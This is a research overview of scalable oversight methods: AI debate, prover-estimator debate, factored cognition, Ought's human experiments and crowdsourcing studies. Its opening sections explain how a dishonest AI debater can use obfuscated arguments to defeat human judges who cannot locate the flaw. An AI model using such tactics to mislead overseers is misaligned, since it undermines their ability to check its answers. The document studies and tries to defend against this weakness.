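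If the committee checked ten of the 100 steps at random, it would have only a 10% chance of finding the flaw. It also can't reject every argument whose critic can't name a faulty step, because an honest argument may also need 100 steps, and a dishonest critic can say, "One of these must be wrong, but I don't know which." In both cases the committee sees a long argument, a vague objection, and probably ten steps that pass inspection. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for comparison and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

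Experts rely partly on experience, which isn't divided into steps that someone else could check. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend with an argument a layperson can check. A proof that an argument's conclusion is false may not show where the error is. For example, a quick test shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to find the factors, and no one knows a practical way to do that. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would fool a judge, because the proof behind the quick test is much easier to check than the claims about factors.

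They thought they could construct more convincing obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, and Barnes told AXRP that their experiments had not robustly shown that the strategy works. The trials are therefore better evidence that such arguments exist than that they would usually win.

If the problem is real, the results for all-powerful debaters are far too optimistic. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. For these, someone can write out the entire argument, and a judge can check it using random choices. This is a serious restriction because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out, an AI system may reach an answer in a short computation while the version people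 can follow is far too long for it to write out.

### Why a question tree needs no liar to go wrong

The same problem can occur in iterated amplification, even though it has no dishonest debater. When a reader asked Barnes about this, she replied that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the model can't answer.

Suppose the committee's chair splits the van company's claim into 100 questions, each about whether one step is right. A tree of people who answered every question correctly would find the flaw, because a tree checks every leaf rather than one path. In iterated amplification, however, a model stands in for whole sub-trees, and the best it can do may be to assign each step a 99% chance of being right. If it has to answer yes or no, its answer will be yes all 100 times. The chair combines these answers into a false conclusion,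 and the model then trains on it.

The model could report probabilities instead, but the chair would still need to know how the errors are related, and an answerer who sees only one step can't tell. A sound argument might produce 100 answers of "99%", just as a flawed one might. To tell the two apart, someone would have to continue the tree down to questions that people can settle, which is the work that iterated amplification is meant to avoid.

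### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover, who argues for an answer, and Bob is the estimator, who only states probabilities. Alice begins with an answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is that the claim in question is true. Each round then goes as follows:

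1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
3. If these imply a different probability for the claim from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she got it wrong.
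4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

At the end, a human judges the last claim. Alice wins or loses according to how far off Bob was and whether she said so correctly. She also receives a small initial reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Bob can answer the van company's argument by saying that exactly one of its 100 steps is wrong and that each has a 99% chance of being right. This is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false, so Alice gains nothing from the inconsistency check. If she picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. To make a profit, she would have to know something about where the flaw is.

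The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. First, if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and the argument's sensitivity is at most ρ, she receives an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. If these conditions fail on a few questions, so does the guarantee. Second, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that shrinks as Bob does more work. When the conditions hold, Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

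The limit on Bob's computation matters because an all-powerful Bob could find the flaw himself. He needs only moderately more computation than Alice if she presents a few sub-claims at a time. But the bound on his computation includes a factor that grows eightfold with each sub-claim. The factor is 64 for two sub-claims and almost 69 billion for twelve, so Alice would have to halve her 100-step argument repeatedly rather than present it all at once. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, so training would have to find him in some other way.

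The sensitivity ρ is defined so that if each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. When an argument needs all 12 of its steps, ρ is 12. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong, but the argument always fails.

An argument that adds up separate pieces of evidence is less fragile than a chain of steps. In an example from the paper, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies find this. With 12 studies, eight support the drug, and two of those would have to be wrong to destroy the majority. If every pair of the eight is equally likely to be the faulty pair, each study is wrong a quarter of the time, so ρ is 4. The number of debates needed for a useful training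 signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, ρᵈ is 64 for arguments like the one about the drug and 1,728 for the 12-step chains.

The stability condition, which requires a low ρ, excludes fragile arguments, meaning those that depend on every detail, as many mathematical proofs do. If Alice is right but has only a fragile argument, Bob can defeat her by assigning slightly low probabilities to many sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones. Rejecting both makes the protocol less useful but keeps the liar from winning. They suggest using proof-checking software such as Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

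The transport expert, as Bob, can now resist the company's argument without finding the flaw. But to argue for keeping the buses as Alice, the expert would still need a stable argument made of sub-claims the expert can answer, and a feeling based on years of experience doesn't provide one.

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem, which defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. It contains no experiments but recommends several for language models, including training the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

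### The hardest step sets the limit

Even debaters who could find every flaw would face a limit that doesn't depend on the number of steps. In a formal model of ideal factored cognition, every statement has a difficulty, which measures how hard it is for a particular person to verify. An argument is a tree of statements, and each split includes a statement that the others together imply the conclusion. One debater, Alice, chooses the tree. The other, Bob, steers towards its hardest leaf, which is the only statement the judge has to verify.

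An answer is therefore as difficult as the hardest leaf in the best available tree. If the judge can verify statements up to difficulty 5, Alice can win with a million leaves of difficulty 4. She loses with only four leaves if one of them has difficulty 6, and a bigger tree helps only if it splits that leaf into statements the judge can verify.

In the committee's tree, members can look up the costs and measure the waiting times. The hardest leaf to verify is probably the claim that these figures justify replacing the buses. Members can split that claim further, for example by asking how much a minute of waiting is worth. But each split adds another claim about how the pieces fit together, which may be just as hard to verify.

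In HCH, the person at the root has to find both the answer and a good tree. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes can be explained in a few easy steps. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. But someone who doesn't know the proof may never think to ask how to get a new prime from a list of old ones.

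If a question has a million possible splits, only one of which is easy, a person with time to try 100 at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Ten thousand people could cover them all by trying 100 different splits each. But the person at the root would first have to think of dividing up the search, and know how to describe the possible splits to the others.

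## Ought's experiments with people who each saw one piece of a problem

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought tried to find out whether real people would find the one easy split among a million, and whether they would notice a faulty step when that step was all they saw. We can't answer these questions from theory. In the early experiments, programmers and readers solved problems in pieces, and in later ones, people judged pieces of an argument. The trials were small and Ought called them exploratory, but they are still the most direct evidence about factored cognition in people.

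### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that take some mathematics and a working program to solve. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, had suggested the game, and Ben Goldhaber ran it for Ought.

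The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over the notes and the code, and the handoffs continued until someone computed the right answer, which the website can check automatically.

Ought signed up 103 programmers, who started 40 problems. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people, and the players solved four problems in 48 hours of work. Ought thought that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. Four of the chains went like this:

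| Problem | Turns | Time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with good progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Off by 0.00000001, so unsolved |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

Four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds. Most of the volunteers played only a few times, so each problem got little work. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, about what a single programmer would need without any handovers. Many chains may have failed only because they ran out of players.

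The chain of 41 made substantial progress and did not run out of players, but one line of its program recorded the first digit of a number wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. A player had ten minutes, and had to understand the problem and a fairly large program before they could suspect that line.

Players' progress depended heavily on the notes others had left. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no next step, and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player got furthest when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players also came up with ways to help each other, such as labelling notes in square brackets and crossing out whatever the next person could skip, and some spent a whole turn tidying up.

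### What a relay can't test

The relay is the arrangement in Ought's taxonomy where people take turns working on one partial answer. Every player could see the whole problem and usually had to understand it. Nobody had to combine answers from separate helpers. The notes also grew as the chain got longer, which a question tree is meant to avoid. The experiment therefore tested how well people hand over unfinished work and provides only indirect evidence about trees.

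The faulty line would also be hard to catch with a tree, though. A different person could check whether each function in the program does its job. But someone would first have to describe that job correctly, and a person who had misunderstood how to record the first digit would probably repeat the mistake in the description.

Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the experiment in 2020, concluded only that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient on these problems than one person working alone. They said "probably" because they had not run a rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve as they learned to divide problems and coordinate. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has read the relay more pessimistically, as evidence against splitting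 problems in this way.

### Trees that took too long

In late 2018, Ought also ran actual question trees in seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each workspace. They finished only a few of the questions, because an hour was usually too short for a divided question.

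Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It provisionally concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but suspected that the trials had not yet reached the hard part.

The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much they could read and write, for instance to 400 characters each. It also introduced "oracles", participants who had all the background information and unlimited time. The oracles answered the sub-questions that everybody expected could be split up, which left the other participants to work on those where this was in doubt.

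In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces, which it called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. And if an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding them from tiny pieces as long as people can tell which answers are good.

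The new trials were games in which a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of an album. The answers came from two experts who had read the review, one honest and the other trying to deceive the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, and could ask up to six questions. Each question started another game of the same kind, in which a new judge chose between the two experts' replies. The experts could lie about anything except the review's exact words and where they appeared in it.

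These trees grew too large as well. If every judge used all six questions, the first three levels below the root would contain 6 + 36 + 216, or 258, contests. After more than two months of work on one real tree, 22 people had worked on 195 assignments for 42 sub-questions, and nobody had yet chosen an answer at the root. Ought responded by letting the two experts agree on the most interesting branch and concede the rest, which made the game much more like debate.

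Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. The strategies players found tended to suit the rules of the game and the music reviews rather than questions in general. Even skilled players misread things, so several people had to do each task and vote. After months of these experiments, Ought acknowledged that it had not shown that the method worked reliably, and decided to have its own staff devise strategies and test them on very small trees.

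### Judging arguments about films

The resulting experiment removed the live questioning. Experts wrote short arguments in advance, and other people judged them one step at a time. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and colleagues.

Each argument was about a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Even if the claim was false, the expert then built a claim tree to support it, with a few subclaims each backed by quotations from the review. Another expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which could only be further quotations, such as ones showing that the first expert had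 taken something out of context.

The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttal quotations, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. Judges answered in percentages, and at least four people judged each step.

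The system accepted a claim only if every step passed. This rule makes sense when somebody is arguing for something false, because the argument has to go wrong somewhere. A step passed if a chosen percentile of the judges' ratings exceeded a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges rate a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%.

For comparison, Ought had people judge simpler versions of each argument. At depth 0, they saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. The full version, with subclaims, had depth 2. Ought counted the quotations as a level, so only the full version divided the judging of an argument into separate steps, with an average of 4.2 steps.

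### Accuracy at each depth

Ought wrote 51 claim trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments about these 49 trees. Ought's best results at each depth were as follows, with the counts for depths 0 and 1 including all 51 trees:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected (49 trees) | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
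| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

When judges who saw only the bare claim had to guess true or false, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims (39%). This was no better than chance, since rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. People therefore couldn't simply guess the answers from what they knew about films.

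The difference between depth 0 and depth 1 mainly shows that evidence helps. The gain from dividing the argument is the difference between depth 1 and depth 2, where judges reached one more correct verdict on two fewer trees. Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths really differ. Judges of the main claim at depth 2 also had more to read. They saw up to 400 characters of subclaims, while judges at depth 1 saw 200 characters of supporting quotations.

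All three accuracy figures are probably too high, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true, then reported the accuracy on the same trees. Three other combinations of settings at depth 2 gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, and Ought found that combinations with high accuracy were rare. It had set a threshold beforehand based on earlier work, but the experiment had changed too much for that threshold to be useful.

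The best setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is almost the lowest rating, and a threshold of 23%. With 4.2 steps in a typical tree and about 7.5 judgments on each, one very low rating out of about 32 could be enough to reject the whole argument. A step was also less likely to pass when more people judged it, and Ought had not kept the number of judges constant.

The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. The judges were also rather trusting. On average, they usually rated even false claims as more likely true than not. Their ratings still helped somewhat to distinguish false claims from true ones. When Ought used the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings for every step, nine trees with false claims had a step rated below 25%, but only one tree with a true claim did.

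The system rejects a claim if any step is weak, so it becomes more likely to reject true claims as trees grow. At depth 2 it accepted 42% of the true claims. If steps passed or failed independently, and every tree had the average number of steps, each step in an argument for a true claim would have passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, an argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 could eventually settle more claims than trees of depth 2, but this would require much more dependable judgments of each step.

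### Why false claims passed and true ones failed

Ought examined the trees that the system got wrong when it used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Nine false claims had passed and 12 true ones had failed, often for several reasons.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these establishes that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular, though together they seem to. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic view of history.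 The expert who wrote the rebuttals could not point out the missing evidence, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation cannot show that something is missing.

Eight of the nine also contained a step that was still complicated. Judges had to weigh a quotation against its rebuttal or work out exactly what a phrase implied, which is the kind of work that splitting was supposed to make easier. Some of it may never become easy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people split up hard questions in AI safety research, some of the parts will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. Splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, even if some parts stay hard.

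Other evidence was misleading out of context. One expert had to support the false claim that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these phrases may well think of teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Other parts of the review made this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. Ought explains that in cases like this, a short quotation can make a false claim look more than 60% likely, although anyone who reads the whole review would give it less than 10%. A 200-character rebuttal often can't correct the impression, because the relevant context may be spread over a 5,000-character review.

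A true claim can fail for the same reason. One film review had a paragraph describing how the main character, Ruth, puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole implies that the film is good, but no single sentence in it says much about the film's quality. The book-summarising model had a similar problem with resentment that builds up through many small details.

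### Faults that better work could fix

Some of these errors came from how people carried out the experiment. For eight of the 12 true claims that failed, the expert who built the tree had made a mistake, such as writing a vague claim or an overly specific subclaim. For two others, it was unclear whether the main claim was true at all. That leaves only one or two clear cases in which the method rejected a good argument. More careful experts, and a second person to check their work, would probably have prevented many of these errors.

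The false claims that passed are more worrying. In five of the nine, the only faults Ought listed were missing evidence and complicated steps. Better training might help judges notice what is missing, and Ought also proposed letting the expert write rebuttals as claims in their own words. The expert could then write, "Nothing here shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement." A judge could check this easily because it concerns only the four subclaims on the screen.

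A rebuttal about the whole review, such as "The reviewer never says that the activists are at school," is harder to check. The judge would have to read the review, or split it among 25 people who each read 200 characters. Splitting it would work for an explicit mention of a school, but much less well for irony or for the paragraph about Ruth, because each reader could truthfully report that they found nothing in their piece about whether the film is good. Larger trees might still catch these nuances if someone found the right intermediate questions, such as how the reviewer seems to feel about Ruth. Ought expected larger trees to help but had not tried them.

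The experiment also gives little idea of how well the method would work on other claims. Ought's staff wrote the claims, knew what the experiment was for, and had instructions to choose claims that a tree of depth 2 could support well. Whoever wrote a claim also wrote the argument for it. Such claims should have been relatively favourable to the method, which makes the mixed results more noticeable. Many judges also saw more than one step from the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said it had influenced them.

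### What Ought did next

Owain_Evans (2020) announced the results in a forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and summed them up as partly successful but brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. Wei Dai, a long-time participant in discussions of AI alignment, later left the only comment, which got no reply. He found the experiments inconclusive, noted that the further ones Ought had talked about never seemed to appear, and asked what had happened and what it implied for this approach to alignment.

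Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the results appeared. It then built Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts by breaking questions down, recording their reasoning and turning their beliefs into probabilities. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored cognition and factored evaluation among the "yet unproven approaches" that might help machines to reason better than people. It also said that human work was too expensive to make good reasoning abundant. Elicit later became a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers, and Ought began splitting questions with language models instead of people.

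Ought's *Updates*, a list of everything it announced, contains no new experiment with people after January 2020. In August 2022, someone asked whether anybody was still researching factored cognition outside Elicit. One member of Ought's staff wasn't sure, and a colleague named a few people at universities and AI companies who were interested. In September 2023, Ought turned Elicit into a separate company, and most of Ought's staff moved there. Ought expected its own operations to be minimal for the next few years (Ought, 2023).

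Ought stopped its experiments before the trees of sub-questions were deep enough, or the judgments reliable enough, to show much about whether factored cognition works. It never published a finding that the approach doesn't work.

### Later experiments with people

Nobody appears to have repeated the relay or the film-review experiment with people, but several studies have since tested something similar to one part of them.

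The experiment most similar to the relay is Aghayi and LaToza's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*. They asked 28 developers to write parts of a program for an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone in the usual way. The others worked in groups of seven on small tasks, each of which came with a description of one function and everything a developer needed to know about it. The groups got 5.76 times as much done as a single developer, but each member was less productive than someone working alone, by a factor of about 1.3. The quality of the code did not differ significantly. New developers made their first contribution after 44 minutes in the groups, compared with 164 minutes when working alone.

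This result is far better than the relay's, probably in large part because nobody had to work out a task from ten pages of notes. But there were only two such groups, and Aghayi and LaToza did not count the work of designing the program and preparing it for splitting. In a question tree, the answerers have to do that work too.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), 32 people answered exam questions, compared pairs of answers, then compared pairs of those comparisons, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the later stages. Most of this gain came from the additional work, since a majority vote among seven independent answers, which takes about as much effort as the last stage, was right 86% of the time. On a harder English test, the last stage reached 67% and the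 vote 57%. When people judged answers and critiques written by AI models instead, accuracy stopped rising at the last stage and often fell slightly. Everyone in the study saw the full question and all the earlier work on it, so people had more to read at each level, as in the relay.

Partitioned judgments come closer to Ought's idea that no one needs to see the whole problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes sending a multiple-choice question to a specialist who judges only whether one option is wrong. Combining many of these verdicts gives an estimate of how often an AI system is right, even if no specialist could answer any of the questions. However, the verdicts don't build on one another, so there is no tree in which a mistake could pass upwards.

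Most of the later work with human judges has been on debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), 19 people took turns as debaters and judges on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges did significantly better when they heard two opposing debaters than when they heard a single adviser who might be wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two AI models raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser did not improve it. These judges, like Ought's, had to rely on experts who knew more than they did. But they read the whole debate, so they could notice when answers from different rounds didn't fit together. A judge who sees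 only one step of a claim tree can't do this.

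## Studies of paid crowds working on pieces of a larger task

Researchers in human-computer interaction had been dividing work among strangers for years before Ought began its relay. They hired people on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone can post or accept short tasks for small payments. Most wanted to produce something, such as an article, rather than find out how far thinking can be divided. To finish it, somebody had to put the pieces back together, a step that Ought's trials seldom reached.

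In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) reviewed 68 papers on crowd work in which one person's output feeds into another's task. They distinguish problems that come from the workers, such as fatigue, from problems that come from the workflow, such as errors that cascade from step to step and results that lack coherence. Better workers might be less careless, but a mistake made despite their care could still spoil the next step.

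### Workers who plan the work themselves

The person who pays for crowd work usually decides how to split it. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, asked whether the workers could do this instead. Their system, Turkomatic, runs something close to a question tree:

1. **Pricing:** A worker judges whether a task is simple enough to do for the payment on offer.
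2. **Dividing:** If it isn't, workers break it into simpler tasks, and each of these goes back to the first step.
3. **Solving:** If it is, workers do the task.
4. **Voting:** Other workers vote on what the first ones produced.
5. **Merging:** Workers combine the solutions into an answer to the task above.

If the chair of the town committee posted the question about buses and vans, the first worker would presumably decide that nobody could answer it for a few cents. Others might divide it into cost and service, then divide each of those. In Ought's taxonomy, an answerer splits a question because 15 minutes isn't enough to answer it. Here a stranger decides by comparing the effort with the pay. They may accept a task that needs splitting because they want the money, or split an easy one out of caution.

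Turkomatic's crowd was only partly successful when it planned without supervision. Quality improved substantially when the requester, who posted the original task, could watch the plan grow, change tasks and solutions, and ask for new ones. The designers also found that workers needed to see the overall plan as well as their own task.

Whoever divides the cost question might add "How long would riders wait?", because a cheap service is poor value if nobody uses it. Voters who saw only the list of cost questions would probably approve of it. But the service branch already contains the question about waiting times, so the town would pay for the answer twice and might get two different figures.

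Because the requester knows what the answer is for, the improvement is good evidence for splitting a task when somebody is in charge, but it is no evidence that a tree of subquestions would work if nobody saw the whole task.

### Articles at about $100 each

*The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), by Nathan Hahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, describes a system that produces articles answering questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, without any person having to keep the whole task in mind. The researchers fixed the stages in advance. According to the National Science Foundation's account, *Crowd-augmented cognition* (2016), workers find good sources on the internet, copy out the useful passages, group them by topic, and look for pictures or videos. The system then has to join the pieces so that the article reads as if one person had written it. Each task takes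 five to ten minutes and pays $1.

Sorting the passages into topics is the hardest stage to divide, because someone who sees only ten passages can't know which topics the other two hundred contain. The team built a separate tool, Alloy, for this stage. Workers first suggest meaningful categories and pick typical examples of each. A machine-learning program uses the examples to sort most of the passages, and workers then sort those it couldn't place. Alloy gave better results at a lower cost than earlier crowd sorting methods.

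The team tried the system on 11 questions. Spice (2016), in *Big Thinking in Small Pieces*, reports that an article cost about $100. If all of that went on one-dollar tasks, it paid for about 100 of them, or between 8 and 17 hours of work. One person could probably write a decent article about drains in less time. Aniket Kittur, who led the research, thought the cost might fall a good deal if readers would accept a list instead of a coherent article, so recombining the pieces seems to have accounted for much of the cost.

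Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, which included the top five Google results and pages that the workers' research had cited more than three times. Some of those pages were by well-known experts. The exception was a travel question about the best day trips from Barcelona, where the system didn't beat existing sites. Kittur attributes this to strong competition, since travel is a big business online. The reviewers were also crowd workers, and they judged how useful an article was. Their ratings are a reasonable test of whether the pieces fit together but a weak test of accuracy, since a reader can't tell whether advice about a drain is right until they try it.

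Still, this is probably the most encouraging result in crowd work for anyone who hopes to divide thinking into small pieces. The method may have worked partly because nobody had to guess the right sub-questions beforehand; the headings came from the material the workers had found. Kittur told Spice, "You don't just pick an arbitrary structure and fill-in the blanks." If workers had collected passages about on-demand vans and then sorted them, they might well have made a pile about driver shortages, although the committee's tree had no branch for it.

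But advice about drains is also easy to divide. A tip about plungers stays true whatever another worker writes about drain cleaner, and a worker who misses one tip does little damage. Dividing a task is much harder when two pieces make sense only if someone reads them together.

### Fifteen documents and a hidden target

Li, Manns and colleagues (2019), in *Dropping the Baton?*, chose a problem of that kind. They hired 325 people on Mechanical Turk to solve a fictional terrorist plot, adapted from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. The instructions named four men who would set off a bomb made of C-4, a plastic explosive, at 9 a.m. on 30 April 2003. The workers had to identify the target, which was the New York Stock Exchange, using 15 reports, most of them around 400 words long. Ten of the reports were relevant, and the other five were meant to mislead.

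The work went through five steps:

- Three people rated how relevant each document was, and a majority decided whether to keep it.
- One person wrote down the important facts from the documents that remained, and a second corrected the list.
- Three people tagged each fact with any possible target it mentioned and with the known facts it bore on. The system then collected the facts about each location into a profile.
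- Three people judged which location was the most likely target.
- One person wrote up the case for that location, and another revised it.

Li and colleagues varied how much each person saw in the first four steps. People in one group saw one item (a document, fact or profile) at a time, those in a second group saw three, and those in a third saw all of them. These three groups worked from the previous step's output. A fourth group also saw one item at a time, but the researchers replaced the input to each step with the ideal version from the exercise's answer sheet. Comparing the fourth group with the first shows how much harm came from errors in earlier steps.

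Everybody knew the root question and the basic facts of the case, so this was a gentler test than a question tree in which leaf answerers know neither. None of the groups that relied on earlier workers found the exact target:

| | One item at a time | Three at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 57 | 21 |
| Relevant documents kept, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Irrelevant documents kept, out of 5 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 4 |
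| Facts written down | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Relevant documents ignored when writing down facts | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Locations considered | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Location chosen | An apartment in Queens, New York | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |

(Li and colleagues give both one and three as the number of irrelevant documents that the middle group kept.)

### How an alias hid the answer

One of the four terrorists, Joed Shearper, worked for a vending-machine company under the name Devon Citopper, and the job gave him a pass to the Stock Exchange. Some documents used only the terrorists' false names, and a different document linked those names to the real ones. Someone who knew only the four real names had no reason to think a report about Devon Citopper mattered.

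The group that saw one document at a time rejected three relevant documents, two of them because of aliases. One of the three was the only document about the Stock Exchange. Rejecting it removed the Exchange from the places to consider, so the group could not have found the right answer however well everyone worked afterward. Three people voted on each document, but this did not help because all three lacked the same fact.

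Workers also let misleading documents through because the same lack of information kept them from ruling these out. Some thought the documents might be "worth looking into".

People who saw several documents together could connect them. Both groups with more context kept the report about the Exchange. One worker who saw three documents at a time matched telephone numbers in one of them to addresses and employers elsewhere, which showed who had been making the mysterious calls. But at the next step, these groups had more to read, and nobody wrote down any facts about the Exchange.

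### Errors that spread and errors that disappeared

Li and colleagues describe three ways a mistake at one step could affect the next. Later workers inherited an error when they passed it on or lacked something an earlier worker had left out. They compounded an error when they built new mistakes on it. Sometimes they removed an error without knowing it was one, which the paper calls an "accidental cure".

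The carpet shop shows how later workers can repeat an earlier worker's error. Another of the terrorists, Cedric Whappadder, owned the shop and kept explosives in the basement. An accomplice telephoned to say he would pick up a carpet, meaning the explosives, but one worker wrote that Whappadder himself would pick up the carpet. Li and colleagues had five pairs of people write up the final case for the group that saw one item at a time, and four of the pairs repeated the error. The fifth pair wrote little more than that the attack would be in April.

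Errors often compounded because of coincidences. Most of the documents dated from mid-April 2003, and writers joined relevant facts to irrelevant ones because the dates matched. In the group that saw one item at a time, two misleading documents had passed the first step, and three of the eight locations considered at the end came from irrelevant documents.

Workers had to connect each fact to the known suspects, weapon and time. Some other misleading facts dropped out because workers found nothing to say about them. Later workers dismissed places that weren't worth attacking, and at least one realised that the carpet was really C-4 and reasoned that the target must be near the shop. They could do this because everybody could see the outline of the case. Someone who saw only the question "Who is picking up the carpet?" would have had nothing to check the story against.

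A document that the first step wrongly kept could still be dropped at several later points, but one that it wrongly rejected could not be recovered. Li and colleagues therefore advise passing more of each step's results on to the next, even if this adds some noise and more reading.

Most of these workers also treated the earlier analysis they received as correct, whereas expert analysts usually go back to the raw material before they rely on a colleague's conclusion. The workers, however, had no documents to go back to. Ought's pointers would have let them open the original report, but they would have done so only if they suspected a problem.

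### How much context each step needed

More context helped with some steps and got in the way at others:

| Step | What Li and colleagues recommend | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing relevant documents | 3 to 15 short documents at once | One document can reveal why another matters |
| Writing down facts | One document or less | People with more to read ignored whole documents |
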